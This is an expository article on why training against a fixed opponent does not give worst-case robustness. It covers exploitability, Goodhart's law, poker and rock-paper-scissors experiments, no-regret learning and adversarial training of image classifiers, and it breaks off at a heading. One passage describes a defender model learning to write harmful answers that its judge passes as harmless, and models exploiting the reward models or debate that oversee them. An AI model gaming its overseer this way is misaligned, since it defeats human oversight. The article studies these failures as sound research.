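# Training against a fixed adversary: why beating one opponent does not give robustness, and what self-play changes

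## What a score against one opponent measures

Many machine-learning systems have to perform against an opponent. A poker program faces other players, an image classifier may face someone who alters pictures to fool it, and a chatbot faces users who try to talk it into giving forbidden help. Developers usually train such a system by having it play or answer many times, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The easiest opponent to supply is a *fixed adversary*, which never learns, such as a scripted player or a file of known attacks. The alternatives let the opponent learn too. A *co-adapting adversary* trains against the system during the same run. In *self-play*, the system practises against itself, a past copy of itself, or a model trained alongside it.

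A system trained against a fixed adversary usually learns to beat it, but this does not show that the system is hard for other opponents to beat. Game theory has separate terms for these two properties.

### Training score and worst-case value

A *policy* is a rule that determines a player's action, or the probability of each possible action, from what the player can observe. A poker policy determines how often to bet with each hand. A language model is also a policy, and its actions are the words it writes. The *opponent* follows its own policy, which can be as simple as always sending one particular attack. When the game ends, each side receives a number called its *payoff*. In a two-player *zero-sum game*, the payoffs always add up to zero, so one side wins whatever the other loses. An example is a game in which a defender gains a point for each attack it blocks and the attacker loses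 a point.

Write V(π, σ) for the average payoff that policy π earns against opponent σ. Training against a fixed adversary σ₀ is a search for the policy with the largest

V(π, σ₀).

A perfect search ends at the *best response* to σ₀. A developer who does not know which opponents will turn up wants something else, a policy with a high *worst-case value*:

W(π) = the minimum of V(π, σ) over all opponents σ.

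Some games favor one player, so even the best policy can have a low worst-case value. The *exploitability* of π is therefore measured relative to the *game value* v\*, the highest worst-case value of any policy, and equals v\* − W(π). A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) explains that in two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium policies are the ones with the highest worst-case value. An equilibrium policy earns at least v\* on average against any opponent, so its exploitability is zero.

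Two inequalities follow. V(π, σ₀) can never be lower than W(π), because σ₀ is one of the opponents over which the minimum runs. The training score is therefore an upper bound on the worst case, and on its own it puts no floor under it. Now take the best response b. An equilibrium policy would already score at least v\* against σ₀, so b does too, while W(b) cannot exceed v\*. The distance between b's training score and its worst case then splits into two parts:

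V(b, σ₀) − W(b) = [V(b, σ₀) − v\*] + [v\* − W(b)].

The first bracket is what b wins from σ₀'s mistakes. The second is b's exploitability, which is how much a new opponent can win from b's mistakes. Training increases the first bracket but does not limit b's exploitability.

*Adversaries with Incentives* argues that training for the worst case, where opponents aim only to do harm, is needlessly conservative. It proposes modeling opponents as pursuing their own goals, within a set of incentives that the developer thinks possible. This still requires protection against a range of opponents, though a narrower one, so protection against one opponent is still not the same as protection against many.

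### Three attacks, two policies

In this made-up example, a defender chooses between two policies and an attacker chooses among three attacks. Each entry is the share of attempts the defender blocks.

| Policy | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Score when training on attack 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Training on attack 1 selects A. Anyone who cares about the worst case selects B.

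The defender can also mix the two, using A with probability q and B otherwise. Its training score is then (80 + 20q)% and its worst case is (80 − 60q)%. Training on attack 1 pushes q towards 1, and for every point the defender gains against attack 1, it loses three against the other attacks. The worst case is highest at q = 0, so the game value is 80%, B has zero exploitability and A has an exploitability of 60 points.

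An attacker that learned would soon switch to attack 2 or 3, where A blocks 20% of attempts and B blocks 80%, so further training would favour B. Training against a fixed attacker could also have selected B. If a share p of the attacker's attempts use attack 1, policy A blocks 20 + 80p per cent of all attempts, which exceeds B's 80% only when p is above three-quarters. Training against a fixed adversary can therefore produce a robust policy if the adversary happens to have the right mixture of attacks, but finding that mixture is most of the work of solving the game.

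### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimisation. Here the goal is W(π) and the proxy is V(π, σ₀). Early in training the two plausibly rise together, since a poker program that stops folding its best hands does better against everybody. Later gains in V come increasingly from exploiting one opponent's habits.

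Of the four variants that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, two describe the training itself. In the *regressional* variant, picking the policy with the highest proxy score also picks for the difference between proxy and goal. This happens with any imperfect measure, and it is fairly harmless: *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's earlier post on the subject, points out that the top-scoring option remains the best bet when nothing else is wrong. The *extremal* variant is worse. Strong optimisation moves the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, and policy A sits in such a region. The *adversarial* variant needs an agent with other aims who takes advantage of the chosen measure. A fixed adversary cannot do that, but whoever attacks the finished policy can. (The *causal* variant, in which an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal,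 comes in with judges, below.)

In small games, researchers can compute exactly how fast the gap grows. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, used Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough for a computer to search completely. They wrote 24 flawed opponents, half with one or two glaring blunders and half with slight errors spread over all their decisions, and computed the exact best response to each. These best responses earned on average 1.169 chips a hand more than the game value. The most exploitable best response could lose 6.11 chips a hand beyond the game value to an opponent designed to exploit it, about the maximum the game allows.

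Training against a better opponent may not fix this. In a separate comparison by Li and Huang, the best response to the opponent closest to equilibrium was the most exploitable strategy of all, at 3.01 chips a hand. This happens because many actions earn almost the same amount against a nearly perfect player. A best response always takes the marginally better action, so it ends up as an extreme strategy for only a tiny gain.

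The same experiments also tested policies between equilibrium and best response. They used a variant of a method from *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007), which solves a modified game where the opponent must follow the known policy with probability p and plays freely otherwise. At p = 0 the solution is an equilibrium policy, and at p = 1 it is a full best response. Against an opponent that called bets far too often, Li and Huang found that p = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. A developer can therefore exploit a known opponent moderately without making the policy much more exploitable, but training to convergence against a fixed adversary adds nearly all of the best response's weakness.

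Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and the decline does not always appear. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimised proxy rewards with increasing pressure in small simulated worlds, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They varied the reward function, not an opponent, so the percentage does not carry over. But the decline can also be absent when training against a fixed opponent, because if σ₀ were the hardest opponent for every policy, the training score would equal the worst case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is merely useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In their proofs, the form depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure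 and goal arise. The move from B to A is harmful in this sense, as the worst case drops from 80% to 20%.

One objection to applying Goodhart's law here comes from John Maxwell's *The Goodhart Game* (2019), which discusses adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a classifier err, and finds the comparison with Goodhart's law little more than an intuition pump. In Goodhart's law, the system itself picks something to maximise a score, and no adversary picks the input. An adversary can also find errors in any classifier that makes them, whatever its training target was. *Review and Outlook*, a researcher's blog post, records the contrary interpretation that adversarial examples arise because networks overfit to their training goal. Maxwell seems right that exploitability can exist without any Goodhart effect, since an untrained policy is exploitable too. But training against a fixed adversary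 does contain the step he asks for, a learner maximising a proxy. Goodhart's law explains why this step can make the worst case worse, though not every weakness that an opponent later finds.

### What exactly is fixed

The word "fixed" covers several arrangements, and they invite different shortcuts.

The opponent's *policy* may be fixed, as with a scripted poker player or a frozen copy of an earlier agent. Such an opponent still reacts within a game, for example by folding when the learner bets, but its rule for reacting never changes. The learner can work out that rule and build its play around it.

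A *stored set of attacks* is a list prepared in advance, such as a thousand harmful prompts or a folder of doctored images. The learner now maximises an average of V over the list. It can do this by learning a general defence or by recognising the items on the list, perhaps through some superficial feature they share. A longer and more varied list makes recognition harder, but the average can still be high when the result on a rare item is bad. In the table, for example, A has the higher average whenever attack 1 makes up more than three-quarters of the attempts.

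An *attack procedure* looks more demanding because it computes new attacks for each new version of the model. For example, it might alter an image step by step in whatever direction most increases the classifier's error. If f is the procedure, the learner maximises V(π, f(π)), which equals the worst case only if f finds the most damaging attack on every policy. Otherwise, the learner can raise its score either by becoming robust or by becoming a model on which f searches badly. The training score looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an *adaptive attack*, which is designed or optimised against the particular defence.

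In each arrangement, a *held-out attacker*, one that played no part in training, serves as a second proxy. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the second proxy's errors must be independent of the first's for this to work, which is also why researchers set test data aside. A held-out attacker that uses the same tricks as the training attacker doesn't meet this condition.

### Does a game escape the law?

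In a short online post, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir makes the bold claim that Goodhart's law really applies only to a static objective, and that adversarial or multi-agent training can in principle overcome it because the objective is the outcome of a game with agents who adapt. On this account, the other agents need only keep producing inputs on which the learner fails, which forces it to generalise; they don't have to keep improving the training objective. Sudhir thinks this is the basic reason any reasonable method for supervising AI systems on tasks that humans struggle to check would have to involve several agents, as a debate between two models does.

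In the notation above, the claim is close to true by definition. The goal is to maximise the minimum of V(π, σ) over all σ, and V(π, σ₀) is only a proxy for it. A learner that maximises the minimum itself has no proxy for Goodhart's law to apply to. But an opponent that learns may not find that minimum. It may get stuck on one kind of attack, or fall so far behind or pull so far ahead that neither side learns much more. Theory offers guarantees for *no-regret learners*, whose average score approaches that of the best single fixed choice in hindsight, but there is no such general guarantee for a large neural network in training.

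Even with a perfect opponent, much of the game usually stays fixed. For example, a language model might train against an attacker, also a language model, that starts from a given set of prompts and can use only certain moves, such as rewording a request within a single message. The model's minimum score over the attacks these rules allow is again only an upper bound on its true worst-case score, because the rules exclude other attacks, such as spreading a request over ten messages.

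The *judge*, the model or program that decides whether an attack succeeded and so supplies the reward, is a harder problem. If it makes mistakes, the players optimise its verdicts rather than V. A defender can then gain by writing harmful answers that the judge passes as harmless, and an attacker by provoking harmless answers that the judge marks as harmful. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, one of their causal effects, in which the measure changes but the goal does not. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* rates several approaches to alignment by the risk that the main system learns to exploit the helper that trains or checks it. It rates this risk as equally high for learned reward models and for oversight by debate, one of the game-like methods that Sudhir has in mind. These ratings are subjective, as the article notes, and they do not refute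 the claim about games. They suggest that the claim holds for the part of the objective that adapts, and that optimisation will push the players towards exploiting the part that does not.

### Measuring exploitability with a new opponent

To compute W(π) exactly, a program has to work through every position the game can reach. Li and Huang's program does this for Leduc hold'em in about three milliseconds. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, which is too many for any program to work through.

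Timbers and colleagues describe the usual substitute, which is to freeze the policy under test and train a new opponent against it until the opponent stops improving. To the opponent, a frozen policy is just part of the environment, like the shuffle of the cards, so the two-player game becomes a single-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) can handle. The amount the opponent wins beyond the game value is a lower bound on exploitability, because the opponent may miss the best line of attack. A large value therefore proves that the policy is weak, but a small one doesn't prove that it is strong.

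An opponent can miss most of a policy's weaknesses if it wasn't trained to exploit that policy. Timbers and colleagues matched a learned Leduc policy with a near-equilibrium player, which won 0.72 a game from it. Exact best responses would have won about 2.39 a game, averaged over the two seats. The near-equilibrium player was almost unbeatable, but it wasn't trained to exploit this opponent's mistakes, so it left most of them unpunished.

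How much a learned exploiter misses varies with the policy it plays against. In Leduc and in Liar's Dice, a small bluffing game, the exploiters trained by Timbers and colleagues recovered between 86% and nearly 100% of the exact figure. In a simplified form of Texas hold'em, they did about as well against random play but recovered only 69% against a policy that always calls, one of the simplest there is. An older method that relies on built-in poker knowledge recovered 99% against the policy that always calls but only 65% against random play.

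In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained a program in the manner of AlphaZero, which learns by self-play combined with search. Their exploiter learned to beat a snapshot from early in training, after 50,000 updates, but found no way to beat snapshots from 100,000 updates onwards. Yet the finished program could not beat the conventional chess engine Stockfish above Stockfish's level 5, so ways of defeating it very probably existed. They attribute the exploiter's failure to a lack of signal, because an exploiter that never wins a game has nothing to learn from.

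One precaution is to train several exploiters and keep the highest result. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies games among thousands of agents, does this with three learning methods. The two weaker methods came within 3% of the strongest on two tasks and within 6% on a third. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because similar learners can miss the same weaknesses.

Researchers regularly use this method. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests Solly, a self-play agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training a separate exploiter for each seat against frozen checkpoints of the agent. The exploiters' winnings fell to about 0.25 units a round against the more advanced checkpoints. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a policy trained in a single-player setting was easier to exploit than almost all the policies from two-player training. But new exploiters still succeeded in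 90 to 96% of attempts against three of the two-player methods.

When figures are this close to the maximum, exploitability is also a limited measure of skill. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player who loses to one very clever line of play with a player who always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, but they are not equally good. The researchers suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs before it starts to win.

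## Rock-paper-scissors: fixed opponents, self-play and no-regret learning

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough that we can work out by hand what training does to a policy. Both players choose at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The winner gains 1 point, the loser loses 1, and a tie scores 0. Neither side has an advantage, so the game value is 0.

### One biased opponent

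If the fixed adversary plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, always playing paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average of +0.1 points a round.

| Policy | Average against the biased player | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 |
| Always paper | +0.1 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.1 | −1 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 |

A policy that mixes the three moves earns a weighted average of their scores, so no mixture beats paper alone, and training that runs to completion produces a policy that always plays paper. An opponent who always plays scissors then wins every round. Even if the adversary played rock only 34% of the time and the other moves 33% each, the best response would still be paper every time, with an average gain of 0.01 a round and a worst case of −1.

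The uniform mix wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties a third, whatever the opponent does. It is the only policy with a worst-case payoff of 0, because against any unequal mix the opponent has a move that wins more often than it loses.

### Training against the latest version

Self-play against the latest frozen copy replaces one fixed adversary with a sequence of them. If the paper player is frozen and a new version is trained against it, the new version learns scissors, the next learns rock, and the one after that learns paper again, so the fourth version is identical to the first. Exploitability stays at 1 throughout. But each version beats its predecessor in every round, so a developer who tracked only that win rate would wrongly conclude that the player was improving.

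A program that does the same thing within a match fares just as badly. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) had 43 programs from two tournaments of the early 2000s play matches of 1,000 rounds. One program, Copybot, always plays the move that beats its opponent's last move. It lost by 997 points to the opponent that did best against it.

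### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed *fictitious play*, in which each player instead counts how often the opponent has used each move in all past rounds and plays the best response to those frequencies. Brown conjectured that this would solve any two-player zero-sum game, and Robinson proved it in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951).

Suppose two players both start with rock and break ties between equally good moves by switching away from the one they just played. Both then play rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times, and so on. They keep cycling through the moves, but over time they play each about equally often.

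| Rounds played | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 4, 5, 3 | 0.08 |

After t rounds, the averaged policy has an exploitability of exactly 1/t. This result depends on the tie rule. If the players keep their current move at a tie, runs of the same move grow longer, and the exploitability after ten rounds is 0.3 instead of 0.1.

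Robinson's proof uses two averages. The average payoff that the first player's best single move would have earned against the second player's past moves is never below the game value, and the corresponding average for the second player is never above it. Robinson showed by induction on the size of the payoff table that both averages converge to the game value. The theorem holds whether the players update at the same time or in turn, and Robinson noticed that taking turns seemed faster in numerical examples. Textbooks usually have the players update together, but Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's version used a different order.

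The proof gives a very weak guarantee of speed. For a table with three moves a side, its induction guarantees that the two limits will come within 0.03 of each other, but only after about 300 billion rounds. In the run above, they came that close after 67 rounds.

A player who uses fictitious play in a real match can also be exploited, even though the average of its moves converges. Each move is still predictable, so an opponent who keeps the same counts can win every round. Freqbot2, a similar bot in the tournament collection, plays to beat the opponent's most frequent move, and it lost one pairing by 999 points out of 1,000.

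### Regret and the Hedge update

*Regret* measures what went wrong for Freqbot2. Let x_t be the learner's policy in round t, y_t the opponent's, and u the learner's payoff. After T rounds, the learner's average regret is

max over moves a of (1/T) Σ u(a, y_t) − (1/T) Σ u(x_t, y_t).

The first term is the score the best single move would have earned in hindsight, and the second is what the learner earned. If the opponent played rock 40 times, paper 30 times and scissors 30 times, always playing paper would have earned 10 points. A learner that earned 4 has a total regret of 6 and an average regret of 0.06 per round. A fictitious player whose opponent predicts every move loses 1 point a round. The opponent's moves are spread almost evenly, so any fixed move would have roughly broken even, and the average regret is close to 1.

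A no-regret learner brings this average down towards zero against any opponent, including one that knows the learner's method. *Hedge*, also called *multiplicative weights*, is a standard way to do it. Every move starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the learner multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on what that move would have earned:

w_{t+1}(a) = w_t(a) · exp(η u(a, y_t)).

The learner then plays each move with probability proportional to its weight. The *step size* η controls how quickly the policy changes. With η = 0.1, a learner that starts at one third each and sees the opponent play rock once moves to about 33% rock, 37% paper and 30% scissors. After the same move, fictitious play could jump to 100% paper.

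The proof that this keeps regret low follows the total weight. With n moves, the total starts at n. For payoffs between −1 and 1, its logarithm rises each round by at most η times the learner's expected payoff plus η²/2. At the end, the total must be at least as large as the weight of the best single move, whose logarithm is η times that move's total payoff. Combining the two and dividing by ηT gives

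average regret ≤ ln n / (ηT) + η/2.

The best step size is η = √(2 ln n / T), which makes the bound equal to η. With three moves and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.015.

### Two guarantees

If two no-regret learners play each other in a zero-sum game, their averaged policies approach equilibrium. Let g be the first player's average payoff over the run, x̄ and ȳ the two averaged policies, and e₁ and e₂ the average regrets. Payoffs are linear in each policy, so playing x against every y_t in turn earns the same on average as playing x against ȳ. The first player's regret therefore gives

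max over x of u(x, ȳ) ≤ g + e₁.

The second player receives −u, so its regret gives

min over y of u(x̄, y) ≥ g − e₂.

Subtracting the second from the first removes g:

max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y) ≤ e₁ + e₂.

The left side is the sum of the two averaged policies' exploitabilities. For two Hedge players after 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, this sum is below 0.03.

The second guarantee needs only one no-regret player, the adversary. Suppose that the learner plays an exact best response to the adversary's current policy in every round. A best response always earns at least the game value v, so g ≥ v. If the adversary has average regret e, then

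min over y of u(x̄, y) ≥ g − e ≥ v − e.

Against any opponent, the learner's averaged policy thus guarantees the game value minus e, which is −0.015 in this example. This holds even if the learner overfits completely to the adversary in each round, because the adversary changes gradually in response to all of its experience, so the learner's successive overfitted policies together cover the game. If the adversary switched to its own best response each time, the pair would return to the cycle of paper, scissors and rock.

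*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) uses this construction for image recognition. The Hedge algorithm assigns weights to n classifiers, and in each round an attacker finds the most damaging small change to an image for the current weights. The attacker's averaged policy comes within δ of the best damage it could guarantee against every classifier after a number of rounds proportional to ln n / δ².

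### Where the guarantees stop

Both guarantees apply to the average policy, but developers usually release the last checkpoint. To play the average, a system would pick one of its T saved policies at random before each game and use it for the whole game. In a game with several decisions, averaging the action probabilities at each decision gives a different policy, unless the average weights each saved policy by how likely it was to reach that decision. Averaging the parameters of neural networks has no such guarantee. A smaller pool of saved opponents, like those used for laser tag and StarCraft II, is a practical compromise.

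The last checkpoint can be worse than the first. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that two Hedge players drift away from the equilibrium when it uses every move, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Players that start with exactly equal weights stay at the uniform mix, but with a slight initial bias they spiral outward around it. Close to the uniform mix, each round multiplies their distance from it by about √(1 + η²/3). At the step size used above, the players circle the equilibrium between 13 and 14 times in 10,000 rounds and finish about 44% further from it than they began, while their average strategies approach it.

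Randomness makes this worse. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that in a randomised version of the method, the average policies still approach equilibrium, but the current policies end up giving some moves almost no probability. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) finds similar behaviour in almost all zero-sum games, though one of its main theorems does not cover classic rock-paper-scissors.

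*Optimistic* Hedge makes a small change to Hedge by counting the latest payoff twice, as a forecast that the next round will resemble the last one. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that the policies themselves then converge, which fixes the problem with the last checkpoint. In rock-paper-scissors, the policies spiral inward at about the same rate as they spiral outward under ordinary Hedge.

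Large neural networks find only approximate best responses, and the second guarantee tolerates some error. If the learner's responses fall short of the best by δ on average, its averaged policy still guarantees v − e − δ. But measuring δ requires the true best response, which the developer lacks. The regret bound for Hedge also assumes that the learner sees what every move would have earned and keeps a separate weight for each. A network that chooses among a vast number of possible sentences does neither.

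Experiments by Lanctot and colleagues show how much this matters even in rock-paper-scissors. They trained standard reinforcement-learning agents against copies of themselves, each with its own network, then played them against the 43 programs. An agent trained with DQN, a common deep-learning method, lost to one of the programs by an average of 693 points out of 1,000. Q-learning, a simpler method that stores its estimates in a table, lost by 995 when it could see only the previous round. Both agents had trained against an adversary that was also adapting, but their training neither kept regret low nor averaged the policies.

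The proofs also hold only for zero-sum games. In the first derivation, g disappears because one player's gain is the other's loss. In a negotiation, both sides can gain, so the terms do not cancel, and low regret no longer implies that the averaged policies are near a Nash equilibrium. *Fictitious Play* (2025) lists classes of non-zero-sum games where Brown's method still converges, including games with two players and two moves each, and *potential games*, where a single function tracks every player's incentive to change. No general guarantee of this kind covers the social dilemmas that researchers now give to language models.

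### What safety costs

A player who uses the uniform mix breaks even on average against any opponent. The best response would win 0.1 points a round against the biased player and a full point a round against a program that always plays rock. A policy between the uniform mix and the best response can win some of these points.

The restricted responses of Johanson and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, are policies of this kind. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the modified game behind them as starting with a coin toss that only the opponent sees. With probability p, the toss determines that the opponent must follow a known model. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) interprets p as the learner's confidence in its model.

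In rock-paper-scissors against the biased player, the solution takes only three forms:

| Probability p that the model holds | Restricted response | Gain against the biased player | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.83 | One third each | 0 | 0 |
| 0.83 to 0.95 | One third rock, two thirds paper | 0.067 | 0.33 |
| Above 0.95 | Always paper | 0.1 | 1 |

The middle policy earns two thirds of the available gain with one third of the exploitability. It does this by never playing scissors, which loses to the biased player, and by keeping some rock to protect against an opponent who plays scissors. A player who instead randomized between always paper and the uniform mix would earn only 0.033 at the same exploitability.

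Johanson and colleagues proved that this efficiency is general. No policy earns more against the model than a restricted response does unless it is also more exploitable. A restricted response maximises p times its score against the model plus (1 − p) times its worst-case value. A policy that is no more exploitable has at least as high a worst-case value, so if it also scored higher against the model, its total would exceed the maximum, which is impossible.

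They tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. One opponent, A60, was a failed earlier program with severe weaknesses. The figures are in thousandths of a small bet won per hand. On this scale, a player who always folds loses 750. The last column averages their published results, excluding A60.

| Player | Against A60 | Against seven other programs |
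|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response to A60 | +2,170 | −472 |
| Restricted response to A60 | +582 | +7 |
| Near-equilibrium player | +93 | +51 |

The best response exploited A60 heavily but lost to every other program. Six best responses that Johanson and colleagues had trained against other programs all lost to A60, even though A60 was a bad player. The restricted response roughly broke even against the seven programs it was not built for, so it was much safer than the best response. The near-equilibrium player was still the better choice against opponents other than A60.

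Combining several responses worked better. Johanson and colleagues built four restricted responses to four programs and used a no-regret method to choose among them during a match. This combination won more than the near-equilibrium player against two held-out programs by other developers. A similar combination of four best responses did poorly against the held-out programs, and its good average against the training programs came from beating one of them by a wide margin.

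An opponent model can also be well founded for some decisions and guesswork for others. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, a follow-up by Johanson and Bowling, handles this by letting the probability p differ from one decision to the next.

Li and Huang apply this version during play. Their program starts from equilibrium, counts the opponent's actions, and treats a deviation as real only once the statistics rule out chance. It then solves for a restricted response, computes that response's exact exploitability, and plays it only if the figure is at most 0.15 chips a hand. Against the same 24 flawed Leduc opponents, the program won 0.209 chips a hand in the last fifth of an 800-hand match, about 18% of what exact best responses won. Tossing a coin to choose between equilibrium and best response, based on the same observations, won slightly more (0.227), but its exploitability reached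 2.04.

The budget matters most when an opponent pretends to be weak. Li and Huang tested an opponent that played far from equilibrium in many of its decisions, without any glaring blunder, until the program adapted, and then switched to a best response against the program. The program lost 0.009 chips a hand overall with the budget and 1.25 without it. This caution slows learning, because confirming a moderate change in one type of decision can take about a thousand observations, and an 800-hand match provides only tens of observations for most types.

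### Forty-three programs

Lanctot and colleagues measure both sides of the trade-off with a collection of 43 rock-paper-scissors tournament programs. An agent's *population return* is its average score over 1,000 rounds against a randomly chosen program. Its *within-population exploitability* is its largest average loss to any of the programs. The overall score is population return minus within-population exploitability.

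| Agent | Population return | Largest loss | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (tournament winner) | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
| Iocainebot (tournament winner) | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B (language model) | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Regret minimiser with history rules | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Random play | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| DQN trained against a copy | −194.5 | 693.1 | −887.6 |

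The regret minimisers' results depended heavily on the alternatives they were compared with. One program in the collection rotates through rock, paper and scissors. No fixed move wins more often than it loses against this program, so a learner compared only with fixed moves can have zero regret without learning the pattern. The plain regret minimisers had population returns of only 48 to 67. Lanctot and colleagues then ran a separate learner for each possible previous round, which raised returns to between 165 and 178 but also raised the largest loss to between 48 and 91. Adding six simple rules to the available choices, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's last one, worked better. Returns were then 157 to 165, and the largest loss fell to between 16 and 24.

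PopRL trained against one of the 43 tournament programs in some matches and against a second PopRL agent, which was also learning, in the rest. As an extra task, it had to identify its current opponent. This mixture follows the restricted response, with the tournament programs as the known opponents and the other learner as the free one.

PopRL's score of 247 is partly a training score, because PopRL had practised against every program in the test. Lanctot and colleagues measured the effect of such practice with a related agent that trained only against the programs. It earned about 220 a match when it had trained on all 43, but when they withheld ten programs from training, it earned 120 to 130 against those ten. Much of what it had learned therefore carried over to new opponents, but testing it on familiar ones overstated its return by about three quarters.

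The largest loss to 43 programs is only a lower bound on true exploitability. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new exploiters against the tournament programs, the average largest loss was 420, compared with 316 from the collection alone. The difference could be far greater for the language model, Chinchilla, which had no training on the game. It predicted the opponent's next move from the match history and always played the move that beats it. No program in the collection beat it by more than 46 points, but an opponent with a copy of the model and its instructions could compute each of its moves in advance and win almost every round.

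Regularized Nash Dynamics, which DeepMind had used for the board game Stratego, is designed only to reach equilibrium. As the theory predicts, it lost at most 20 to 40 points to any program and won almost nothing from the weak ones.

### AlphaExploitem

In poker, an agent that remembers earlier hands can play safely against a strong opponent and take more from a weak one. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) gave an agent a record of all previous hands against the same opponent. They trained it against its strongest past versions, a wider range of its older versions, and a fixed set of hand-written weak players, such as one that almost always raises and one that almost always folds.

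In Leduc hold'em, the trained agent won 1.10 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) per hand from the eight weak players it had trained with, and 1.16 from twelve it had never played. An equilibrium player won 0.41 and 0.53 from the same two groups. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of earlier hands from the trained agent, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52, so about half of its profit depended on recognising the opponent during the match.

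Murgoci and colleagues conclude that the agent exploits unfamiliar opponents as well as familiar ones. The raw winnings support this, but the unfamiliar opponents were also easier to beat. The best-response values they report average 1.53 for the familiar group and 1.92 for the unfamiliar one, so the agent won about 72% of what it could have won from familiar opponents and 60% from unfamiliar ones. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the share fell further, from about 94% to 49%. The test was also fairly mild, because the unfamiliar opponents were variations and combinations of the styles used in training.

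The evidence for safety is weaker. AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player in Leduc, but Timbers and colleagues found that such an opponent can leave most weaknesses unpunished. Murgoci and colleagues did not train an exploiter against their agent, and the weak players in the Leduc tests never changed their style. An opponent that pretends to be weak and then punishes the response, like the one Li and Huang used, would be a much harder test.

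## Defences tuned to one attack: image classifiers and language models

A model trained against a fixed attack procedure can raise its score without becoming robust, by changing so that the procedure works badly on it. This has happened repeatedly with image classifiers.

The change that turns a picture into an adversarial example can be too small for people to notice. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, note that such changes cause errors far more often than random noise, even when the noise is much larger. Researchers usually let each colour value change by at most a limit, ε. Most of the image experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with ε set to 8 on a colour scale of 0 to 255.

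### FGSM and PGD

Let x be a picture, y its correct label and δ the alteration. The *loss* ℓ(x + δ, y) is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Training for the worst case means choosing the classifier's parameters θ to solve

min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the training pictures. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this formula to treat attack and defence as one problem. The attacker works on the inner maximum and the defender on the outer minimum.

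Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation. The cheapest is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss once and takes a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y)).

The attack shifts every colour value by the full ε in whichever direction the gradient indicates a higher loss. If the loss were a linear function of the picture, this would be the worst possible alteration within that limit. Changing value i by δᵢ would add gᵢδᵢ to the loss, where gᵢ is that value's gradient, and the total increase is largest when each δᵢ equals ε times the sign of gᵢ. Real loss functions curve, so the single step can miss the worst alteration.

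*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε).

If a value has moved past the limit, the clip operation sets it back to the limit. Stronger versions of the attack repeat the search from several random starting points. PGD-10 means PGD with ten steps. Each step needs another gradient, so training against PGD with N steps typically takes about N times as long as ordinary training. This is why developers wanted FGSM to be enough.

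### How a single step goes wrong

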